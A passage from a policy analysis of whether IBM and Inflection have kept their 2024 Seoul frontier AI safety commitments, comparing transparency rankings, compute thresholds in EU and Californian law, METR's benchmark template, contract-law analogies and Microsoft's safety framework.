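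In public reporting, IBM earned six of the seven points, the same as Google and Amazon. One was for publishing the results of adversarial tests, a point that only four other companies received. IBM lost the seventh point because the safety evaluations in its Granite 3.0 technical report did not include biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear risks, which are the kind of risk that the Seoul commitments are about.

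### The safety team that had mostly left

Only Google and Inflection received the point for empowering a trust and safety team, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft missed. To earn it, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had either enough resources or the authority to act on risks. According to the appendix, which cites Inflection's October 2023 policy, the company's team could block malicious actors and put safeguards in place.

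By the cut-off date, that policy was fourteen months old, and Microsoft had hired nearly all of Inflection's staff nine months earlier. The researchers matched Inflection with Inflection 3.0, a model the company released in October 2024 under Sean White. They therefore credited the company for a safety team that had probably never seen the model. White may have built a new team with the same powers, but the appendix contains no evidence of one.

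The policy also supports Inflection's points for listing its models' limitations, running a closed bug bounty and protecting children, although the child protection point has a second source from 2024. Without the three points that depend on the policy alone, Inflection's score falls to 8 out of 30, or 27%. The bug bounty point looks generous even for 2023, because the researchers' criteria call for enough public information to judge how a programme works and how to take part, and Inflection's was an invitation-only pilot.

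This happened because the researchers used only companies' own publications and excluded press reports. The rule is fair in one way, since every company controls its own evidence. But Inflection had no reason to withdraw a policy that made it look good, and it was largely journalists and regulators who reported that most of its staff had left.

The same rule may have hurt IBM, which got no point for an empowered safety team. Its entry includes a governance product that IBM sells but omits the ethics board. The best evidence of the board's power, its refusal to build the fever camera, came from a Reuters interview and so would not have counted. Even if it had, the board might not have earned IBM the point, because the researchers gave none to Cohere, which had an internal council advising on products but no trust and safety team.

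IBM's score is also out of date. The company received no points for rewarding people who report flaws, but it introduced a bug bounty for Granite after the assessment, in 2025. A new assessment would probably raise IBM's score and lower Inflection's.

In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* marked the first anniversary of the commitments by asking the seven original companies what they had done about them. Wang and colleagues report that Inflection was the only one that did not respond. The request came four months after the Microsoft deal.

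### IBM's 95 out of 100

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models. IBM got 95, the highest score in the three years of the index. The average was about 41, and the lowest score was 14, shared by xAI and Midjourney.

Seven companies, including IBM, wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two people scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. Every company could then see its scores and add or correct information, which raised scores by nearly ten points on average. The index has no single cut-off date because companies chose their main model as of May 2025 (IBM's was Granite 3.3) but could revise their answers until September.

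Of the indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. The best scores in these three groups were 34, 28 and 33. They add up to 95, which was IBM's total, so IBM must have had or shared the best score in every group. Nearly half of IBM's lead over the average company came from the first group, where the average was only 9.2.

IBM earned those 34 points with detailed answers to Stanford CRFM. It named the four companies and organisations that license data to it. It estimated that training the 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 model took 5.66 × 10²³ operations over 120 days, used 757 megawatt-hours of energy and 2.1 million litres of water, and caused 295 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. It also reported how its teams divided their computing time, with 37% going to experiments on the mixture of training data. Few developers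 publish anything like this. Outsiders can use the compute figure to compare Granite roughly with larger models, but the other disclosures have little to do with severe risks.

A company can also earn points by disclosing that it does not do something. IBM got two for explaining that it does not train Granite on customers' prompts, and three more for disclosing that it had bought no new data from human workers. One of its data suppliers does not allow it to reveal what it pays, and IBM got the point for saying so. Scoring this way is sensible for a transparency index, because a clear "no" is useful to the public, but it means that IBM's score of 95 is not a count of good practices.

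None of the indicators is only about severe risks. Eleven cover risks before release: five on identifying and evaluating them, five on mitigations (including protection against theft of the weights) and one on risk thresholds. Going by the definitions, a developer could satisfy most of these by discussing nothing worse than bias and profanity. A few of the indicators on use are also relevant, such as those on reporting misuse and working with governments after release. Another covers a company's commitments to governments, and a company could presumably earn that point by listing a promise it had not kept.

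The result is strong evidence that IBM is open about how it builds Granite, but it provides almost no evidence about how IBM would handle a dangerous model. IBM advertises the top ranking on its Granite models page under the heading "Industry-leading transparency".

The size of IBM's improvement is harder to judge. Its score rose from 64 in 2024, according to Nemko Digital's *The Transparency Divergence in AI*, but 55 of the index's 2025 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. IBM's lead over the average score is a better measure. It grew from six points in 2024 to more than fifty in 2025.

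### Inflection's result from 2023

Inflection appeared in the first edition of the index, in October 2023, for which the researchers gathered public information on ten companies and let them contest their scores. Inflection scored 21 out of 100, ahead of only Amazon, which scored 12. The average was 37, and Meta had the highest score, 54. Wan and colleagues group Inflection with Amazon and AI21 Labs as companies well below the average.

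This result covers Inflection under Mustafa Suleyman, not under White, who has run it since March 2024. Inflection was not among the thirteen companies scored in 2025, and the new indicators would have made any comparison difficult.

AI21 Labs, also a fairly small developer, scored 25 in 2023. By 2025 it had reached 66, well above Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, after submitting its own reports and answering the researchers' questions. Wan and colleagues found that companies that put in this kind of effort scored considerably higher. This suggests that a company could raise a low 2023 score even without IBM's resources.

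### A grade only for those who publish

Stelling and colleagues' 2025 study for SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, is the most detailed look at safety frameworks themselves. It graded twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria, and the scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%. The study did not include IBM or Inflection because neither had a framework to grade.

Oddly, a company can look worse for publishing a weak framework than for publishing none. Cohere, whose framework has no capability thresholds, has a poor score that journalists and customers can quote, while IBM has no score. If IBM published a two-page framework with a single threshold for cyberattacks, it would have done more to keep its promise than it has so far, but it might be ranked last.

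One remedy would be to give every signatory without a framework a zero. If the twelve frameworks averaged 20%, for example, the average for all twenty signatories would be 12%, which would be a better measure of how the Seoul commitments had worked out. But the study set out to compare the content of frameworks, and a zero would treat a missing document as a very bad one. It would also assume that companies below the frontier were obliged to publish a framework, which is disputed. Listing signatories without a framework as "none published", with no score, would avoid both problems and still include them in the results.

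### Why IBM can lead one table and fail another

Similar evidence about IBM was treated differently across the assessments. IBM's list of ordinary harms earned it the transparency index's point on which risks a developer considers. Testing an earlier Granite model for similar harms earned no credit on Wang and colleagues' safety evaluation indicator because the tests left out weapons. The Seoul tracker's assessment was based on whether a company had a policy with limits on severe risks, which a list of ordinary harms could not replace.

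Anthropic's results are nearly the reverse of IBM's. It had the best grade on the Seoul tracker and the second-best score, 80%, on the White House commitments, but was in the middle group on the transparency index, where the average was 36. It had written down what it would do about dangerous models but disclosed very little about its training data and compute. Each company's results are consistent, because a developer can disclose how it builds its models without saying when it would stop, or the reverse.

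IBM may have chosen to focus on transparency because of its customers. Nemko Digital, which sells AI assurance services, describes transparency as IBM's "Unique Selling Proposition" for businesses. The top three companies on the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A bank that wants to use Granite needs to know where the training data came from, because it could face a copyright lawsuit or questions from its regulator. It is much less likely to ask whether Granite could help someone make a chemical weapon, so IBM has less commercial reason to publish the answer.

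The tracker's probable F is more relevant to the Seoul commitments than Stanford's 95, because the F concerns the promise IBM made. But the 95 makes the missing framework harder to excuse. IBM answered 100 detailed questions for Stanford, including one about its data centre's water use, so a shortage of staff or a general habit of secrecy can't explain why it hasn't said what level of severe risk it would refuse to accept.

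## Four ways of deciding which developers are covered

Whether IBM and Inflection count as frontier developers depends on the standard applied to their models. The Seoul signatories chose to compare models with the most advanced in the world. In September 2023 the White House used each company's own best model as the comparison. The European Union and California have since set fixed training-compute thresholds in law, and METR's template for smaller developers relies on benchmark scores.

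California's SB 53 includes some useful criteria for judging such a definition. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the rules will apply, how complicated it is to find out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

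### The world's most advanced models

The Seoul test does badly on all of these. Suppose a company starts training a model in January that should beat everything on the market. A rival releases something better in April, so the company's model is only second best when it comes out in June. The company could not have known in January whether the commitments would cover it. Outsiders can't easily settle the question in June either, because the signatories never agreed on a benchmark.

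IBM was clearly below the frontier when it signed and still is, because there is no sign that any Granite model has ever matched the best models in the world.

Inflection was closer to the frontier. Its newest model in May 2024, Inflection-2.5, had come near GPT-4 on the company's own tests. But OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4o, on 13 May, eight days before the summit. Inflection may therefore have fallen below the frontier after it agreed to sign but before the governments announced the signatories.

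### The company's own best model

The White House commitments that Inflection signed in July 2023 compared models with those of the whole industry, much as the Seoul commitments do. Only the September version, which IBM signed, compared them with the company's own best model.

Under the September wording, IBM's commitments cover Granite 4.2 30B if it is more powerful overall than Granite 4.1 30B, as IBM presumably intended it to be. They would not cover the 3B and 8B versions of Granite 4.2 if those are weaker than the older 30B model. IBM can work this out without knowing what its competitors are doing. It can also make a good guess before training, since companies rarely build a flagship they expect to be worse than the last one.

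The September wording would also have covered Inflection-2 and Inflection-2.5, because each improved on the company's previous best model. It would have applied equally to any better model that Inflection trained after most of its staff had left.

This test is weak because it has little to do with danger. A start-up whose first model was very poor would have to check whether its second could help with biological weapons. The laboratory with the world's best model could release its second-best without applying the commitments, even if that model was stronger than any rival's. Wang and colleagues also thought that some of the commitments were inappropriate for some of the companies, and recommended tailoring them to what each company does.

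### Fixed amounts of compute in European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties apply to open models too.

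The compute figure is only a presumption, however. The legal test, which is close to Seoul's, is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer whose model is above the compute figure can argue that it fails this test, and the extra duties end if the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure. Its guidelines, in the copy published by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

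Unlike the Seoul commitments, these rules have penalties. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to restrict access to a model and to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

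California's line is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. What a developer has to do then depends on its revenue:

- **Any developer of a frontier model** publishes a short report with each new one, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. It reports critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alerts an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.
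- **A large developer**, meaning one that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, also has to publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it annually. It publishes summaries of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It also sends the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

The framework must explain the developer's approach to thresholds, mitigations and outside assessment, so the law now requires the large developers it covers to do much of what the Seoul signatories promised voluntarily.

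IBM's revenue is tens of billions of dollars a year, so California would require a framework from it as soon as it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. California probably would not require one from Inflection. The revenue test includes affiliates, but only if one company controls the other or both have the same owner, so Microsoft's revenue shouldn't count if Inflection is as independent as White says. Inflection could train a model that large and still have to produce only the short report and the incident reports.

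The legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But they recognised that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California might then need another law.

### What IBM agreed to in the EU code

Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that IBM was among the first 26 companies to sign it. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) still lists IBM as a signatory, but not Inflection. Not signing doesn't exempt a company from the law, and a company that doesn't sign has to show its compliance in some other way.

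Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. The third chapter contains ten commitments, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy. Developers promise to adopt a safety framework, identify and analyse systemic risks, and set criteria for how much risk is acceptable. They use those criteria to decide whether to continue developing or releasing a model, and they send the AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. According to an extract in METR's comparison of safety policies, the framework's risk levels must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached.

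This is similar to paragraphs I to IV of the Seoul commitments, except that a regulator reads the results. IBM has signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter doesn't bind IBM now, because Granite's training compute appears to be well below 10²⁵ operations and the Commission does not appear to have designated any Granite model. IBM would have to follow the chapter if it trained a model above that threshold and could not persuade the Commission to exempt it.

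IBM has therefore promised the EU that it will produce a safety framework if it ever develops a sufficiently advanced model. Under the narrower reading of the Seoul text, IBM made the same promise in Seoul. The EU version is clearer because its condition includes a number.

IBM's current duties under the AI Act are fairly light. It publishes its newest large model, *granite-4.2-30b*, under the Apache 2.0 licence, and developers of open-source models may not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

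### Working out the compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

For each token, a model carries out roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In "mixture-of-experts" models, each token passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active for each token, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. Counting all 100 billion would give 1.2 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model above the EU line.

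For Granite 3.0 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, the formula gives 5.76 × 10²³ operations, close to the 5.66 × 10²³ that IBM reported to Stanford CRFM.

The largest current Granite language model has 30 billion parameters (iMagazine's *IBM wypuszcza modele Granite 4.2* (2026) lists the three sizes). The table shows how much training compute it would have needed if IBM had trained it on as many tokens as Granite 3.0.

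| Model | Training compute | Share of the EU line | Share of California's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 8B (IBM's figure) | 5.66 × 10²³ | 6% | 0.6% |
| Granite 4.2 30B (assuming 12 trillion tokens) | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% | 2% |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection's figure) | about 10²⁵ | about 100% | about 10% |

Granite 4.2 30B is very probably below the EU line. IBM may well have trained it on more than the assumed 12 trillion tokens, but would have needed about 56 trillion to reach the EU line and 556 trillion to reach California's. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, it would have needed even more. Reinforcement learning adds compute that the formula leaves out, but if the original run used 12 trillion tokens, the reinforcement learning would have to use more than three times as much compute as that run to take the model over the EU line.

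Inflection-2 used about 18 times as much compute as Granite 3.0 8B. Inflection gave only a rounded figure, so the model could have been just above or just below the EU line. It is also unclear whether Inflection-2.5 was above the line. It used 40% of GPT-4's compute, so it would be above only if GPT-4 used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The status of Inflection's later models is even less clear. If the company still trains models as large as White said it could, one with 300 billion active parameters would cross the EU line after training on 5.6 trillion tokens, less than half the number IBM used for Granite 3.0. But Inflection may be adapting other companies' models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts another's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model originally trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations,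 that means more than 2 × 10²⁴.

### METR's benchmark scores

METR's template bases coverage on what a model can do rather than on its training compute. Its benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics and programming, as well as skills related to biological weapons, hacking and AI research. The company sets a maximum score for each benchmark, and can use a light set of rules as long as its models score below every maximum and it has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

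These tests take little work to run because they mostly consist of questions and programming problems that software can mark. One example is ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures. METR's template lists scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for GPT-4o. METR leaves the limit blank but recommends setting it well below both scores.

Suppose a company sets its limit at 45%. Its current model scores 36%, so it releases the model as planned and publishes the score with it. It also estimates how much more training compute a model would need to reach 45%, and shares its scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months. The next model scores 47%. The responsible team tells the chief executive and the auditor, and the fuller measures take effect immediately, even if the model is below the limit on every other test.

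The company then has to find out whether the model is actually dangerous. It might give people without scientific training harmless tasks that need the same skills as making a weapon, and compare how well they do with and without the model. Before training a more powerful model, the company must make a written case that doing so would be safe, and an outside organisation has to approve that case. The company repeats the full assessment at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times as much effective compute as the last one it assessed. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting an assessment that its security is good enough, it stops developing more capable models until it can.

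METR allows a shortcut that could reduce the cost of testing for a company such as IBM. A developer can sometimes argue that its model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing the model's general abilities with those of one that has already been tested. IBM could choose a stronger model with published results and show that Granite is less capable.

Granite 4.2 30B would probably exceed at least one limit if IBM followed METR's suggestion and based its limits on the best models of early 2024. It solved 57% of the problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 33% for GPT-4o when OpenAI introduced the test in August 2024. The gap is large, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the software that helps models work through such problems has also improved. Inflection-2.5 would probably have exceeded a limit too, since its performance was close to GPT-4's when Inflection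 signed the Seoul commitments.

The template does well on California's criteria. Developers can forecast their scores before training, and outsiders can repeat the tests on any model they can download or pay to use. Its main weakness is that the company chooses its own limits, which it can later raise with the approval of an internal committee and a public note of the change. METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities. A careless developer could also get a low score by testing a model badly. Test questions leaking into the training data would make the score too high, but that would only bring in the stricter rules sooner than necessary.

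### Leaving by standing still

The difference between a moving cutoff and a fixed one is clearest when the model stays the same. The table applies each test to Inflection-2.5 at the time of the Seoul summit and in December 2026, assuming Inflection still offered it then. The last column shows the result for IBM's largest current Granite model.

| Test | Inflection-2.5, May 2024 | Inflection-2.5, December 2026 | Granite 4.2 30B |
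|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Arguably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| White House, September 2023 wording | Covered as a new model | Only a stronger successor covered | Covered if stronger than Granite 4.1 30B |
| EU compute line | Close to the line | Close to the line | Very probably below |
| California compute line | Very probably below | Very probably below | Below |
| METR template with early-2024 limits | Probably above a limit | Probably above a limit | Probably above a limit |

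Under the Seoul test, Inflection could stop being covered if other companies improved their models and it did not. It would not have to withdraw its old model, make it safer or tell anyone.

A fixed compute threshold alone does not let a developer leave this way, because a model that took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train will always be above 10²⁵. Developers that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the law still covers old models. But a developer could then argue that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones, which should be easy for a model from 2023 or 2024. In the EU, a company can therefore also stop being covered by not building more advanced models, but it has to send the Commission its reasons and wait for an answer. California's definition has no such exemption, and it covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model.

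A fixed line becomes less accurate over time. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), tens of models looked likely by April 2026 to pass the EU's line within months. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher line to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission can raise the line without a new law, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so.

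California has the opposite problem, because SB 53's reporting requirement does not cover some frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic would not have to publish SB 53's report for those models. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

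Both problems arise because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in May 2024, which is the EU's threshold, would take about 6 × 10²³ by December 2026. That is far below the threshold and roughly what IBM used for Granite 3.0 8B.

One alternative is to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. It would reflect better methods as well as more compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. Kaplan supports working on shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of their skill at writing code and solving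 scientific problems.

### Whether danger is relative

A relative definition such as Seoul's makes sense if an attacker will always use the best model available. Granite would then add little danger. New dangers should also appear first in the strongest models, so those are the most important to test.

The argument holds only if the better model is just as easy to misuse. The developers of many of the strongest models keep them on their own systems, where they can filter requests and close accounts, but anyone can download Granite and remove its safety training. An attacker might therefore choose Granite over a stronger model, so IBM should compare it with other models people can download, not with the best models in the world.

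European and Californian rules differ on whether such a comparison should count. Under the EU code, developers do not have to meet the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a library book that contains the same instructions, but not ten other AI models that would provide them. California's rule seems better for severe risks, because otherwise each of the eleven developers could point to the other ten, and none would be responsible for the danger they had created together.

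How much a model's danger changes over time also depends on the kind of attack. A model that could find serious software flaws in 2024 may be less useful to a hacker in 2026, because defenders have used better models to find and fix many of the same flaws. But the release of a better model does not make a virus less deadly, and vaccines and other biological defences take much longer to improve than software. The case for an absolute limit is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks.

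An absolute limit would not necessarily count against Granite. The best models of May 2024 seem to have been short of the level at which they could give novices serious help with biological weapons. OpenAI rated o1-preview, which came out four months later, as a "medium" risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. Only in early 2025 did the company describe a model as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help to novices. METR's template includes scores that IBM could use to see where Granite falls in this range:

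| Benchmark | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Later OpenAI model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 57.4% | 73.1% (o1-preview) | 79% |
| BioLP-Bench (mistakes in biology protocols) | 20% | 33% (o1) | 38.4% |

IBM has trained Granite specifically for coding, so its coding score is a poor guide to how it would do on these tests. IBM would have to run the tests, using the same methods METR used for its reference scores. If Granite 4.2 30B scored around 55% on ProtocolQA and 20% on BioLP-Bench, IBM would have reasonable evidence that the model could not give a novice much help with a biological weapon, however capable the most advanced models had become. Scores of 75% and 35% would give IBM good reason to test the model with real novices before publishing the weights of the next version, though they would not prove that the model was dangerous.

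## What becomes of the commitment when a signatory leaves the frontier

The Seoul signatories agreed on what a company should do if it changes its approach to safety, but not on what happens if it stops building frontier models. For Inflection, there are four plausible answers. The commitment may have ended, or it may be suspended until the company builds frontier models again. Inflection may still have been bound by it and missed a deadline in February 2025. Or the duty may have moved to Microsoft with the people who built Inflection's models. IBM's position is different because it may never have had a frontier model.

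### When a change releases someone from a promise

Most promises have unstated conditions. The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote in *On Benefits* that he would go to a dinner he had promised to attend even if it was cold, but not if it was snowing. Nobody expects a guest to list the exceptions when accepting, or thinks that every inconvenience is one.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that a promise binds because it gives someone an assurance they wanted. The recipient can therefore release the promisor, but the promisor can't normally release itself. The recipients at Seoul included at least the British and South Korean governments, and neither appears to have publicly released IBM or Inflection from its commitments.

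Courts have had to decide more exactly when changed circumstances excuse someone from a promise. The Seoul commitments are not a contract, so no court will apply these rules to them, but the cases are a useful guide to what people have considered fair. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), a man had hired rooms in London to watch Edward VII's coronation procession, which officials postponed when the king fell ill. The English Court of Appeal excused him from paying the balance because the procession was the whole point of the hire. Greater expense alone is not enough to excuse a promise. In *Davis Contractors v Fareham* (1956), builders who had promised 78 houses in eight months took 22 months, largely for lack of labour, and the House of Lords held them to the agreed price.

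A party also can't rely on a change that it chose. In *Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers* (1935), a company had hired a trawler that needed a fishing licence. The government gave the company only three licences for five boats, and the company assigned them to the other boats, so it still had to pay for the trawler.

These rules don't help Inflection much, because the change came before the promise. Its leadership and most of its staff left in March 2024, and it signed in May. A second coronation case, *Griffith v Brymer* (1903), is closer. The parties agreed on the hire of a room about an hour after the king's doctors had decided to operate, which made the procession impossible. The judge cancelled the agreement because neither side had known, but Inflection certainly knew that its team had gone, and the British government could have known too.

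Inflection's strategy did change after it signed, when White ruled out competing to build the largest systems. That was a business decision, so it is more like the trawler company's choice than the king's illness. Inflection could answer that it would have fallen behind anyway, because its rivals kept releasing better models. But in May 2024 the industry already expected those releases, and a promise doesn't usually lapse because of something both sides foresaw.

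IBM can't rely on changed circumstances, because its circumstances didn't change. It would have to argue that the promise never required anything of a company without a frontier model.

### The commitment has lapsed

The argument that Inflection's commitment is over has three steps:

1. The commitments concern frontier models only.
2. Inflection no longer has a frontier model and does not plan to build one.
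3. A promise ends when the thing it concerns no longer exists.

The definition in the Seoul text supports the first step, and White's statements mostly support the second. The third step is weak. It holds when what the commitment depends on can't return, as in *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), where a music hall burned down before a series of concerts and the court excused both sides. But a company can return to the frontier by raising money and renting chips. If the commitment had lapsed, Inflection could release the most dangerous model in the world in 2028 without having to set a risk threshold, even though it promised in 2024 to set one and nobody had freed it from that promise.

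If a returning company had to sign again to be bound, it could decide whether to do so just when the promise had become hard to keep. A company that expected trouble with its thresholds would have the most reason not to sign. There is still a reasonable case for a new signature, because one from the people who would have to keep the promise might mean more than an old one from a start-up that has since changed its leadership and business.

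### The commitment lies dormant

Paragraphs I to IV of the Seoul commitments could be read as applying only while a signatory has a frontier model. During that time, the signatory must assess the model against thresholds and halt if necessary. A signatory that leaves the frontier would not break the commitment, but would not be released from it either. AGORA's copy of the text has no end date, so the commitment would bind Inflection again if it returned to the frontier.

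This reading fits the text better than a lapse does, but the commitment might take effect again too late. Nobody can be sure that a model matches the best in the world until it has been trained and tested. A company that waited for that result could no longer do paragraph I's assessments before and during training. It would also be writing its thresholds after seeing its model's scores, and could set each one just above them.

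The remedy is an earlier trigger. A dormant signatory could promise to publish a safety framework before it starts any training run above a certain size, or any run it expects to bring it close to the leading models. The Seoul text contains no such trigger, so the company would have to choose and announce one. Having a trigger makes dormancy a workable answer for the duties that concern particular models, because dormancy is otherwise hard to tell apart from a lapse until it's too late.

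### The framework was due anyway

The duty to publish is different because it had a deadline. On the broad reading of the text, every signatory promised to publish a framework by the French summit in February 2025. On that reading, IBM and Inflection missed the deadline, regardless of what their models could do by then. Neither company published a framework, nobody had released them from the promise, and no change of circumstances excused them.

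On the narrow reading, only companies with frontier models owed a framework, and whether Inflection was one of them depends on the date used. Inflection-2.5 was arguably a frontier model when the commitments were announced in May 2024, but by the deadline nine months later Inflection had nothing comparable to the leaders. A deadline normally sets the last day for doing something already owed, so a company that owed a framework in May 2024 would still owe it after leaving the frontier. If Inflection-2.5 counted as frontier in May 2024, Inflection therefore owed a framework on either reading, while IBM owed one only on the broad reading.

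One obvious objection is that the document would have been pointless. Inflection was a small company with a new team, and a detailed procedure for halting models it would never build might have impressed the governments without making anyone safer. It could even have misled readers into thinking that Inflection was still competing with OpenAI.

The objection is a good reason for Inflection to have written a short framework, but not much of a reason to have written none. Two pages would have been enough to state that its models were behind the best, give the test scores supporting that judgement, and name the score or training run that would trigger stricter rules. METR's template for smaller developers shows that such a framework is possible.

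Missing a deadline also doesn't usually end a duty. Someone with an overdue library book still has to return it. This answer is compatible with dormancy, and the two together seem to me the best account of Inflection's position: it still owes a framework or an explanation, and the paragraphs about assessing and halting frontier models are dormant. The conclusion is less certain for IBM because it depends on the broad reading, but IBM signed a text that could easily be read that way and could have objected before the deadline.

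### The duty follows the people

The last answer is based on the purpose of the commitments, which is to control the risk from very capable models. The ability to build such models comes mainly from a team and its know-how, and Britain's competition regulator found that Microsoft had in substance acquired that ability from Inflection. If the risk moved to Microsoft as a result, perhaps Inflection's duty under the commitments should have moved there too.

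The team left Inflection nine weeks before the company signed the Seoul commitments, so those commitments could not have moved with it. At most, the team could have taken along Inflection's earlier promises, namely the White House commitments of July 2023 and its safety policy of October 2023.

Ordinary rules about promises also weigh against the idea that Inflection's commitment passed to Microsoft. A promise binds whoever made it, and an engineer who changes jobs doesn't bring the old employer's promises to the new one. American courts sometimes hold a buyer responsible for a seller's debts, for example when the buyer agreed to take them on or the sale was really a merger. But they usually look for signs that the seller has dissolved or that its owners now own part of the buyer. Inflection survived and kept its own shareholders. White told Tech Brew that Microsoft "had to make a copy" of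 the code it licensed, so both companies could keep using it.

Moving the duty to Microsoft would also have the odd result that Inflection could hire a new team and return to the frontier with no commitment.

Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments on the same day as Inflection, so Microsoft's own commitment covers anything the former Inflection team builds there. Inflection's commitment did not move with the team, and the protection now depends on what Microsoft promised and how it applies that promise. No one is clearly responsible today for Inflection's more specific plans, such as a detailed paper on safety and wider testing for biological and chemical risks.

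### Whether Microsoft's framework covers the team's models

Microsoft published its safety framework in February 2025, in time for the summit, and revised it a year later. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) traces its origin to the Seoul commitments. It applies to any Microsoft model within its scope, whichever team builds it.

Which models Microsoft checks now depends mostly on the law. It checks any model that counts as frontier under the rules of the European Union, California or New York. It also checks any model it has fine-tuned, whether its own or another company's, if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original's compute. The check begins with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. Microsoft runs these during pre-training, after pre-training, after later training and before release, and repeats them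 at least every six months.

If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft tests it more deeply for dangerous capabilities and rates it low, medium, high or critical on each. For example, a model that gives someone with a general science degree meaningful help in making a known biological weapon rates as high. Microsoft can release a model only after safeguards have brought every rating down to medium or low, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it can't do that.

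The 2026 revision added two risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for either. Matthew Gray thought Inflection had overlooked manipulation in its 2023 policy, which predates the move of the people who built Pi to Microsoft.

Microsoft's recent models can't all be attributed to the old Inflection team. Mustafa Suleyman still leads Microsoft AI, but Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, describes Ali Farhadi as the head of the Superintelligence team that builds the company's frontier models. Microsoft doesn't publish which former Inflection staff worked on which models. The discussion below therefore covers the models of the organisation they joined.

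The first big test was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft AI announced in June 2026 and opened to a public preview in August. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model has 34.7 billion active parameters, and its pre-training and mid-training used 33.55 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

**6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations**

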